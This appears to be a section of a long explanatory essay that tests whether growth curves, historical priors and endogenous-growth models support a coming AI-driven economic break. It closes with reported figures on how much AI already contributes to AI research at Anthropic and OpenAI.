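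The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman cites. One common explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Extra output no longer led to extra people, which broke the last step in Kremer's loop. The loop will stay broken unless something else, such as AI, can take the place of the missing people.

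Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. The formula required it to keep rising, through 2% in 1977 and 2.9% in 1993. By 1977, actual growth had already dropped below 2%, so anyone who followed the growth rate could have seen the forecast failing about seventeen years before the total population fell behind. The total took that long to fall behind because of the high starting point and the large number of young adults.

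Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would need to cut the birth rate by about half. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Most of that decline came from choices that families made for themselves. No worldwide control mechanism brought it about, though the three had assumed that governments would have to engineer lower fertility with great difficulty.

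When the date arrived, the world population was somewhat above 8 billion. Gibbs wrote that day that many countries now worry about too few births. The historian Alan MacEachern told her that he doubted the three had ever believed in their doomsday, and that the article had stayed in circulation for 66 years because the date was so comically precise.

### The same curve with output and chance

The loop could still operate even though the population forecast failed, because a richer world can pay for more research without having more people. Output growth also slowed less than population growth. Roodman therefore fitted a similar equation to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

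Roodman's main improvement was in how he handled chance. Kremer had predicted each observation from the one before, with one random error for each interval. But an interval can last for centuries, and his method left out how shocks build on one another during that time. A plague that delays an invention, for example, also delays everything that depends on it. Roodman let shocks hit the economy at every moment and affect later growth. He used the calculus of random processes, which Kiyosi Itô largely devised in the mid-twentieth century and finance specialists later applied to pricing options. In Roodman's model, actual history is one of many paths the economy could have taken.

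He estimated *k* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. When he ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE, one simulated history exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527. When he started the model from actual output in 2019 instead, the median date was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that growth never explodes was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

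That last figure, like any such probability, depends on the equation being right, which is the main doubt. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make the infinity avoidable, and was struck that it did not.

He tested the fit by running simulations from the data up to a certain date and checking where the next observation fell among them. If the equation described history well, the observations should have spread evenly across the simulated range. But output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, so the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution. The four observations since 1990 were all low in the range, which means it overestimated recent growth.

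World output has recently grown much more slowly than it would have on the smooth curve that Roodman draws towards 2047. On that curve, output should have been growing at about 6.4% a year in 2019, but it grew by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. The curve also puts output at roughly $133 trillion in 2026, 80% above the actual figure for 2019. Reaching that level would have required growth of nearly 9% a year for seven years, far faster than the world grew.

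Steady growth also keeps pushing the projected date back. With *k* at 0.55 and growth at 3.7%, the formula gives about fifty years until the singularity. If growth is still 3.7% a decade later, it again gives about fifty years. A singularity in 2047 therefore depends on growth speeding up enough for the economy to catch up.

Roodman's best argument for taking the curve seriously is theoretical. Standard growth models, which go back to Robert Solow in the 1950s, produce steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects. If investment can also speed up technology, as it surely can, steady growth almost never occurs, and output either explodes or dwindles. Research has been found to yield less and less per unit of effort, but in his illustrative version of the model, it would have to become much harder than American data suggest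 to prevent an explosion.

But in the United States, output per head has grown by a steady 1.7% or so a year since 1820. Roodman admits that he cannot tell whether this steadiness is permanent or a pause of a century or two. He also does not predict infinite output. In one simulation he let growth use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, which is a more modest and defensible claim than an explosion in 2047.

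### Did growth accelerate before industry?

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this line of work and was doubtful. He objected mainly that the ancient population figures are too unreliable to reveal a pattern, and that the industrial revolution may account for most of the fit.

Suppose, for example, that output grew by a steady 0.1% a year before 1700 and by a steady 2% a year since. The economy would have been larger in every fast year than in any slow year. A statistician who fitted the equation would therefore find that growth rises with size and report a *k* above zero, even though size had no effect on growth in either period. Garfinkel also gathered archaeological evidence, based on radiocarbon dates, that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, which looks more like a set of local jumps than a smooth worldwide curve.

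Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in strict proportion to size, which is the case where *k* equals 1. Any *k* above zero still sends the curve to infinity, only more slowly if *k* is small. This is correct and answers the narrow version of the objection, but not the made-up example, where the estimate of *k* is above zero for a reason unrelated to a loop. Roodman's own test also lends support to the objection, since he takes the three high observations in a row as strong evidence that the nineteenth century broke with the past.

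More recent work on population also supports Garfinkel. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko presents a 2025 paper that re-examines von Foerster's pattern with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years, and then gradually sped up. It followed the hyperbola, which would reach infinity in 2030, only from about 1700. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Population has stopped following the curve this century.

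If Yakovenko is right, the hyperbola describes about three centuries rather than ten thousand years, and those are the centuries in which people learned to burn coal and oil. Growth still accelerated somewhat before 1700, so the loop may have operated weakly then. His forecast deserves less trust. He replaces the hyperbola's infinity in 2030 with a peak in the same year, which follows from his choice of a curve that rises and falls symmetrically around that date. The world was still adding roughly 70 million people a year in the mid-2020s, and the United Nations' central projection has the population growing until the 2080s.

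Some economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially, even in modern times. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% fifty years later. In the equation, this means *k* is −1. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts follow this pattern too.

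But Philippon also finds that the yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first date fits quite well with the English wage evidence that sustained growth began around 1600. So even the least explosive reading of the data includes several jumps, with growth slowing in between, and offers no rule for when to expect another.

The choice of model depends heavily on how far back one looks. A million years of population data make growth look hyperbolic, two centuries of American incomes make it look exponential, and modern productivity figures can make it look linear. The long record is good evidence that growth rates can change by a large factor, since they have done so at least twice. Two centuries of fairly steady growth are short by comparison, and give only limited assurance that growth will stay steady for the next fifty years. The record is poor evidence for any particular date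 for another break, because such dates depend on the exact shape of a curve whose early part is largely guesswork.

### Curves through milestones

People were extrapolating history to a final date long before 1960. The American historian Henry Adams was impressed that world coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he proposed that human thought passes through phases, and that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's.

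Adams dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900 and assumed that each later phase would last, in years, the square root of the one before. After the 300-year mechanical phase, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase about four more, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He allowed that the mechanical phase might last until 2000 instead. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

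The rule's result depends on the unit of time, a flaw that better data could not fix. If the mechanical phase is measured in months, it lasted 3,600, and the square root gives 60 months, or five years instead of seventeen. Adams had noticed a real acceleration in the use of energy, but the arithmetic he used to turn it into a date was meaningless.

Kurzweil also uses phases and milestones, with much more data. He charts the gaps between major events, from the origin of life to the computer, and shows that they shrink toward the present. On suitably scaled axes, the points lie close to a straight line. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he dated the singularity to 2045.

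Somebody has to choose the events on such charts, and people remember more of the recent past and tend to find it more important. If the compilers choose events so that the gaps between them are proportional to how long ago they occurred, the chart will show a straight line running towards the compilers' own time, whatever really happened. A careful historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar line through printing, steam and the telegraph. The neatness of the line is therefore weak evidence for Kurzweil's acceleration, though the acceleration may still be real. Estimates of population and output have other faults, but they do not depend on a choice of events.

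Modis, who compiled some of those milestones, reads them as part of an S-curve instead. The standard S-curve, the *logistic*, follows the equation d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*M*), where *M* is the ceiling on *N*. While *N* is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *N* nears the ceiling, growth slows toward zero.

Logistic and exponential curves are very hard to tell apart early on. A logistic lies below the exponential it starts out on by exactly the fraction *N*/*M*, so a process that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential. Errors in population estimates are easily that large. The early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling, and a forecaster who needs to know it has to use other evidence or wait until the curve has visibly bent.

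Even when adoption is well advanced, a forecast of where it will level off can fail, as Modis's forecast of about 72% for internet use did. Kurzweil avoids this kind of mistake because his overall exponential has no ceiling, but he has to assume that whenever one technology levels off, another will take over in time.

World population is the only long series for which this argument has come close to being settled. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues considered the logistic curve and decided it didn't apply to human beings. Two thousand years of data supported them, but the population growth rate peaked eight years later.

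## Is it credible that the break falls in our own century?

Growth curves can't date the next break. A simpler approach is to start by counting past ones. The last 12,000 years contain only two clear breaks, farming and industry, or three if the first cities and states are counted separately. A forecaster who predicted a break in each of those 120 centuries would almost always have been wrong.

Many people have thought their own time was special. In the third century BCE, Li Si urged the king of Qin, whom he advised, to conquer China's other states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He was partly right, because Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later. Even *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog post predicting that AI will bring enormous change within fifty years, concedes that such predictions are usually wrong.

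### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous period that humanity must survive before it can spread through the galaxy. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that our time is quite unlikely to be the hinge. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. Money invested at 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so he thinks altruists should generally wait to spend unless the present offers exceptional opportunities.

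MacAskill begins with a *prior*, the probability we should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. He treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being among the *m* most influential of *n* people is then *m*/*n*, just as a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there. If people settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could still be to come. The chance that we are among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

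Raising the probability of a claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this ratio a *Bayes factor*. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and he doesn't see why informal arguments about AI should count for much more.

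MacAskill also finds it fishy that we would live at the most important time ever. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but we still believe what we see when the cards are dealt. If they come out in perfect order, however, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that people who conclude that their own time is the most important should likewise suspect their reasoning. Current events are more vivid to them than past or future ones, and those who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it.

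Toby Ord, another philosopher, proposed a different prior, which MacAskill rejects partly because it would have predicted that the most influential people had very likely lived already. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, makes a more basic objection. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast future, whereas Parfit thought our time was critical because that future might never happen. Since we don't know *N*, the number of people to come in millions, the prior should be the average of 1/*N* over the possibilities, rather than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Small values of *N* dominate the average of 1/*N*. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's lower figure.

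In an earlier draft, which Mogensen quotes, MacAskill counted centuries instead of people and set the prior for living in the most influential century at one in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, the prior must be at least 10%, because no later century could then be more influential.

None of these figures is the probability of a break, because any number of centuries can contain a break and only one can be the most influential. MacAskill also argues that people become more influential as knowledge and morals improve, so the most influential people are probably yet to be born. That could be true even if AI transforms the world economy by 2060. His prior is a serious obstacle to the view that the first superintelligent machine will settle the fate of the universe, but it is a much smaller claim that AI will be a third event on the scale of farming or industry.

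### Years, births or doublings

We can estimate a starting rate for this smaller claim from history, but the rate depends on whether we count centuries, births or doublings of the world economy. Suppose breaks occur at random, at a constant average rate per unit counted. If that rate implies λ breaks over some future period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). The table applies this formula to two past breaks.

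| What we count | Total so far | Next 100 years | Chance of a break in 100 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 120 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| People born | 100 billion | 13 billion | 23% | 12% |
| Doublings of world output | 15.5 | 4.3 | 42% | 24% |

The total for births is Mogensen's conservative figure, and the projection assumes that births continue at about 130 million a year. The doublings are based on Roodman's estimates of past output and assume future growth of 3% a year.

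The answers differ 25-fold, though all use the same two events, because each row is based on a different assumption about what causes breaks. Centuries are the right unit if breaks happen regardless of what people do, as asteroid strikes do. Births are better if breaks come from ideas and each person has about the same chance of having a good one. Doublings, which Hanson's growth modes also rely on, make sense if breaks depend on accumulated wealth and technology.

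Centuries seem the worst unit for estimating how often breaks happen, since a few million people in 8000 BCE invented far less in a year than eight billion do now. Counting doublings of world output is also a problem, because output has doubled six or seven times since 1820 and nobody knows whether that means another break is due or that the industrial era is unusually stable. With only two past breaks to count, the true rate could also easily be several times higher or lower than we estimate.

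A constant rate may be the wrong assumption. *Presenting the Case* compares breaks to epidemics. A virus dies out if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, but it can sweep through a population if that number is 1.1. If AI has a similar threshold, such as learning new jobs faster than people can retrain, a long quiet period beforehand is weak evidence that no break is coming, and it can't show where the threshold lies.

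### Growth that can't last

The rarity argument treats the continuation of present trends as the safe default. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that it is not safe in the long run. If the economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing its mass by that of a hydrogen atom:

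(4.5 × 10¹² suns × 2 × 10³⁰ kg) / (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms

Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's, and nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. If anything, the atom count is too high, because astronomers think most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter. But with a thousand times fewer atoms, the economy would reach the limit only about 350 years sooner. At 1% growth, reaching it would take about 16,000 years. MacAskill makes a similar calculation himself, and considers rapid growth the best argument that our time is unusually influential.

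*More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* is Karnofsky's reply to readers who objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. His original essay had already granted that such an economy is imaginable, but only after changes far beyond any in history, which would themselves be a break.

Other readers asked why a limit thousands of years away should concern anyone now, which Karnofsky addresses in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*. This objection is harder to answer, because if growth is equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in ours is only 1.2%, slightly below the table's figure for counting centuries.

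Nor does the calculation show how growth will end. Karnofsky describes three possibilities:

- **Stagnation.** Growth fades to nothing, perhaps so slowly that nobody living through it would call it a break.
- **Explosion.** Growth speeds up until it meets the same physical limits. The economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20.
- **Collapse.** A catastrophe ends growth for good, or ends humanity.

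He doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run. That inference depends on the accuracy of the growth curves, which have overestimated recent growth.

### How much proof should we demand?

In another essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky asks how strong the evidence must be before anyone should believe that this is the most important century. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are more than ten million, and the prior probability that ours is the most important falls below one in ten million.

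His main reply is that anyone who expects a future that long should also think we live near its beginning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. If that chance is spread evenly, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century of the launch. Karnofsky's own estimate for this century was 15% to 30%, so he accepts that he still has to justify a roughly hundredfold difference.

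He tries to narrow it by listing ways the present is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the centuries before, and people have been working on AI for less than a century.

These facts support his case less than they seem to. If the economy grows at a steady rate, it adds as much in its latest doubling as in all the time before. The comparison with earlier history would hold in every century of a long industrial era, so it doesn't single out ours. Growth, science and computing are also parts of the same development, so we can't count them as three independent pieces of evidence. The short history of AI is more useful because it bears directly on when AI might succeed.

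Karnofsky also distrusts arguments as general as the one from rarity. Somebody presumably has to live in the most important century, and a rule that would reliably lead them to conclude they don't looks dangerous. That is a fair objection to people who refuse to consider the evidence, but not to a low prior, which enough evidence can overcome.

### A prior for human-level AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates when AGI will arrive. He counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody has yet built AGI.

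The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one attempt, there were 64 failures, which gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. But if the founders of the field had used the same rule, they would have put their chance of success at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten.

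Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a much lower chance, 1/*N*. In the version he uses most, the chance of success in the year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* at 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. Over fifty years, it is 12%.

He bases the value of 300 on several comparisons, all of which he considers weak. The most relevant is with a list of eleven ambitious scientific and technical goals, which took a median of 75 years to achieve. Another uses the rarity of breaks. If there have been two transformative events, and the chance of one is proportional to technological progress, AGI should have had a chance of at most 1 in 130 in its first year. Counting two events in 12,000 ordinary years instead would give 1 in 6,000.

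The same choice matters if we think the attempt to build AGI began long before 1956. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE. If every year since then counts equally, the 4.2% falls to 0.2%. If each year instead counts in proportion to its population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate is about 3%.

Davidson also counted each 1% increase in total AI research effort as an attempt, which raises his central estimate for 2036 to 8%. If he instead counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate rises to 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so his model counts many attempts within a few years. His overall estimates combine these approaches and allow some chance that AGI is impossible.

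| AGI by the end of | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists the method's weaknesses, above all that it ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. This made Davidson's near-term probabilities too high when he published them, because AI was then far from AGI, and would make them too low once systems came close.

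In his model, the failures so far are weak evidence against AGI, reducing the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% would have had to believe, before research began, that it would probably take centuries. But AGI might not cause a break, so the chance of a break caused by AGI is lower than the chance of AGI itself.

### How far can evidence move the prior?

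Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Davidson's 20% is odds of 0.25. In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds, or odds of about 2. Moving from Davidson's figure to Karnofsky's requires specific evidence about AI with a Bayes factor of about 8 (2/0.25).

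The factor would have to be nearly 120 if we start from the 1.7% that comes from counting centuries, and 200 million if we start from MacAskill's one in a hundred million. These priors are for different claims, so people who argue about whether the evidence is strong enough should check that they are starting from the same prior.

A factor of 8 requires only moderately strong evidence, such as an observation with an 80% chance of appearing in a world on course for AGI this century and a 10% chance otherwise. But persuasive arguments can add only so much, because, as MacAskill worries, the reasoning behind them may be flawed. If people would find equally persuasive arguments for a coming break in 10% of the centuries that don't contain one, the Bayes factor for having such arguments cannot exceed 10. A factor of 10 would raise a probability of 1.7% to about 15%, and one of 20% to about 71%.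 Nobody has counted how often such false alarms occur, so the true limit could be higher or lower.

Direct observation is less vulnerable to this problem. The prior probability of any given order of a shuffled pack of cards is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but we believe the order we see because we would rarely misread the cards. It would be similarly hard to mistake machines that did the work of human scientists unaided, or a decade in which the world economy grew by 10% a year.

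## Could AI make economic growth accelerate again?

The main argument that AI will speed up growth is that it could restore Kremer's loop between people and ideas, which broke when families became smaller. A richer economy could build more AI researchers even if people didn't have more children. But researchers also use up the easy discoveries, so growth accelerates only if their numbers rise quickly enough to make up for that.

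### When ideas can buy researchers

Economists usually study this with an equation that grew out of a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *L*^λ *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If it is lower, some duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they make the search easier, as the microscope did in biology, and negative if they mostly leave harder problems to solve.

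Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *cL*^λ *A*^(φ−1). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology advances unless φ is at least 1. Growth can still be steady if the number of researchers keeps rising, which is how Jones explains the steady growth of rich countries.

Now suppose that output can buy AI researchers, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *bA*, where *b* is another constant, gives

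d*A*/d*t* = *cb*^λ *A*^(λ+φ)

This equation has the same form as the one behind the 1960 doomsday forecast, with λ + φ − 1 in place of *k*. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ + φ is above 1, exponential if it equals 1, and slows over time if it is below 1. The table shows one case of each, with λ at 1 and technology initially growing at 2% a year.

| | φ = 0.5, so λ + φ = 1.5 | φ = 0, so λ + φ = 1 | φ = −0.5, so λ + φ = 0.5 |
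|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of technology | 29 years | 35 years | 41 years |
| Second doubling | 21 years | 35 years | 59 years |
| Third doubling | 15 years | 35 years | 83 years |
| Level after 100 years | Infinite | 7.4 times the start | 4 times the start |

In the first case, technology after *t* years is 1/(1 − 0.01*t*)² times its starting level, which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 100. In the last case, it is (1 + 0.01*t*)² times its starting level. The number of AI researchers grows as fast as technology in all three cases, so having them does not guarantee an acceleration. They still help below the threshold. If φ were −0.5 and the number of human researchers were fixed, with no AI researchers, technology would reach only 2.5 times its starting level after a century, instead of 4 times.

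### What economists have concluded

Machines could also speed up growth without making any discoveries. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the machines produce half their own value in goods each year, that their owners reinvest half of those goods, and that 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, and a shortage of workers doesn't slow it down.

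If technology also keeps improving, each machine produces more, so the growth rate keeps rising, though it never becomes infinite. If machines take over research as well, output can become infinite at a finite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that this can happen even in a partly automated economy if new ideas raise output enough. They identified conditions but did not give a probability. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed both kinds of model, those in which capital reproduces itself and those in which it improves itself, and concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

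In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether gross world product will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Like Roodman, he thinks the long acceleration ended because extra output stopped increasing the supply of labour. AI could restore that link if it could replace workers in nearly all tasks. In that case, he considers explosive growth this century plausible but far from certain.

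In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times as fast as is typical in today's leading economies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100 at about even. Since this figure covers both steps, it implies that the odds of explosive growth are at least about even once the automation has happened. They warn against high confidence in explosive growth, partly because it requires growth models to hold far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

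### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared American productivity growth with research effort. They found that research productivity, the growth that a given number of researchers can sustain, falls by about 5.3% a year and so halves about every 13 years. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

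If research productivity kept falling at this rate for fifty years, it would end up at about one fourteenth of its present level. The United States would then need fourteen times as much research effort just to keep growing at the same pace. Poorer countries could still supply many more scientists, but with world population heading for a peak, they seem unlikely to fill the whole gap. Without AI researchers, growth may therefore slow rather than continue at today's pace.

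The same data give a rough value for φ. American productivity grew by about 1.7% a year while research productivity fell by 5.3% a year, so each 1% of progress cut research productivity by about 3.1%. If λ is 1, φ is 1 − 3.1, or −2.1, and λ + φ is −1.1. This is far below the threshold, so on these figures growth would not accelerate if the supply of AI researchers only kept pace with technology.

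The estimate for chips is very different. Research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip rose by about 35% a year. Each 1% of progress therefore cut research productivity by only about 0.2%, which makes φ about 0.8 and λ + φ about 1.8. The chip estimate may matter more than the economy-wide one because AI researchers run on chips, so better chips let the same budget run more AI researchers.

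AI software also seems to be above the threshold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the "returns to research effort", *r*, which equals λ/(1 − φ) in the equation above. As long as φ is below 1, *r* exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. On the Bloom figures, *r* is about 0.3 for the whole American economy. For three subfields of AI, Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI took over all AI research, and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

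The estimates of *r* rest on little data, and they assume that software will keep responding to effort as it has so far. They also describe only one small field, so someone who accepts them could still think that medicine, construction and farming are well below the threshold, as the economy-wide figure suggests.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two ways an acceleration in one field could spread. Better technology in one field can speed up research in others, and higher output can pay for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors. The 5% is strikingly small, but full automation of software research is a much stronger assumption. Nobody has shown that AI can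 do all of that research, and most of the dispute is about the last few tasks.

### One slow task can hold back the rest

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The project now takes ten days, so it is ten times as fast, and improving the AI at those tasks can't shorten it further. If the AI instead does its 90% ten times as fast as before, the project takes 19 days, and the speed-up is only 5.3. In general, if machines take over a share *p* of the work, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*), a rule programmers know as Amdahl's law.

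Code review has already become a constraint at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how the company's AI system, Claude, began to write code faster than people could review it.

Aghion, Jones and Jones similarly argue that growth in the whole economy may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. As machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further progress in making those goods matters less. In rich countries, for example, farming became enormously more productive and is now a small part of the economy.

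Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later tried to estimate how strong this effect would be. Their *Past Automation and Future A.I.* fits a model to the record of automation in the United States and then runs it forward, with machines gradually taking over production and research. In the model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but very slowly, because the tasks that people still do improve slowly and hold back everything else. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The model assumes that AI will follow the pattern of past automation. People who expect a break reject that assumption, but the model shows how little growth might change if they are wrong.

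The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the source of the figure of 0.71% over ten years. He obtains it by multiplying four numbers:

- AI can affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI will save 27% of the labour costs of each such task, the average in early experiments.
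- Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7%. If firms used AI for every task on his list, the gain would still be only about 3%. His method works well for modest changes over a few years. He leaves out any acceleration of science because he does not expect much of it within a decade, and his measurements of savings come from systems that are now several years old. His estimate is a reasonable challenge to forecasts of an immediate boom, but we can't use it to judge whether the research loop will drive growth by the 2070s, because his calculation omits that loop.

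People who expect explosive growth have two good replies to the bottleneck objection. First, a limit can be real and still be very high. If bottlenecks capped the effect of AI at a tenfold increase in output, spread over fifty years, the economy would grow to 44 times its present size, instead of 4.4 times without that effect. That is growth of nearly 8% a year, easily enough to count as a break, although growth that fast would stop at the cap. Second, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite bottlenecks or physical limits seldom work out how much growth those limits would permit.

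The automated share can also keep rising. Going from 90% to 99% of the work allows a further tenfold speed-up, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Growth therefore depends on how soon machines can take over the tasks that are hardest to automate, and on whether people will always have to do some of them. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues may have been thinking of such tasks when they forecast growth of only 3.5% in a world where AI surpasses humans at *most* work.

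Neither side has good data on this. Past automation is a poor guide to the effects of machines that can learn new jobs, and the models that predict explosive growth depend on an assumed rate of automation that nobody has observed.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The loop would probably appear first in AI research, because the work is mostly digital, researchers can often measure success, and companies can put a better system to work on the next one almost immediately. People call this process recursive self-improvement. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI progress, and others only for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential. Feedback in the first, weaker sense is clearly happening.

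The figures in the table are relevant to the stronger version. The first two come from Chan and colleagues. The third, fifth and sixth come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The fourth comes from an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Willison guesses that the chart's steep rise in late July began when staff gained access to a new model.

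| Measure | Change | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed under only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026; 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running AI coders | Grew 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | OpenAI, about itself |
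| Median daily spending on AI per OpenAI researcher | Near zero in February 2026; about $600 in late August | OpenAI, about itself |
| How much more productive Anthropic's staff think AI makes them | About 4 times | Staff survey by Anthropic |
| The same for technical workers more widely | 1.4 to 2 times | Survey by METR |

Nobody outside the companies has checked the first four entries in the table, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating behind the 26% figure. Most of the entries measure how much companies use AI, and a company can use far more AI without learning much more. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, even though the automated share of the company's research had risen steeply.

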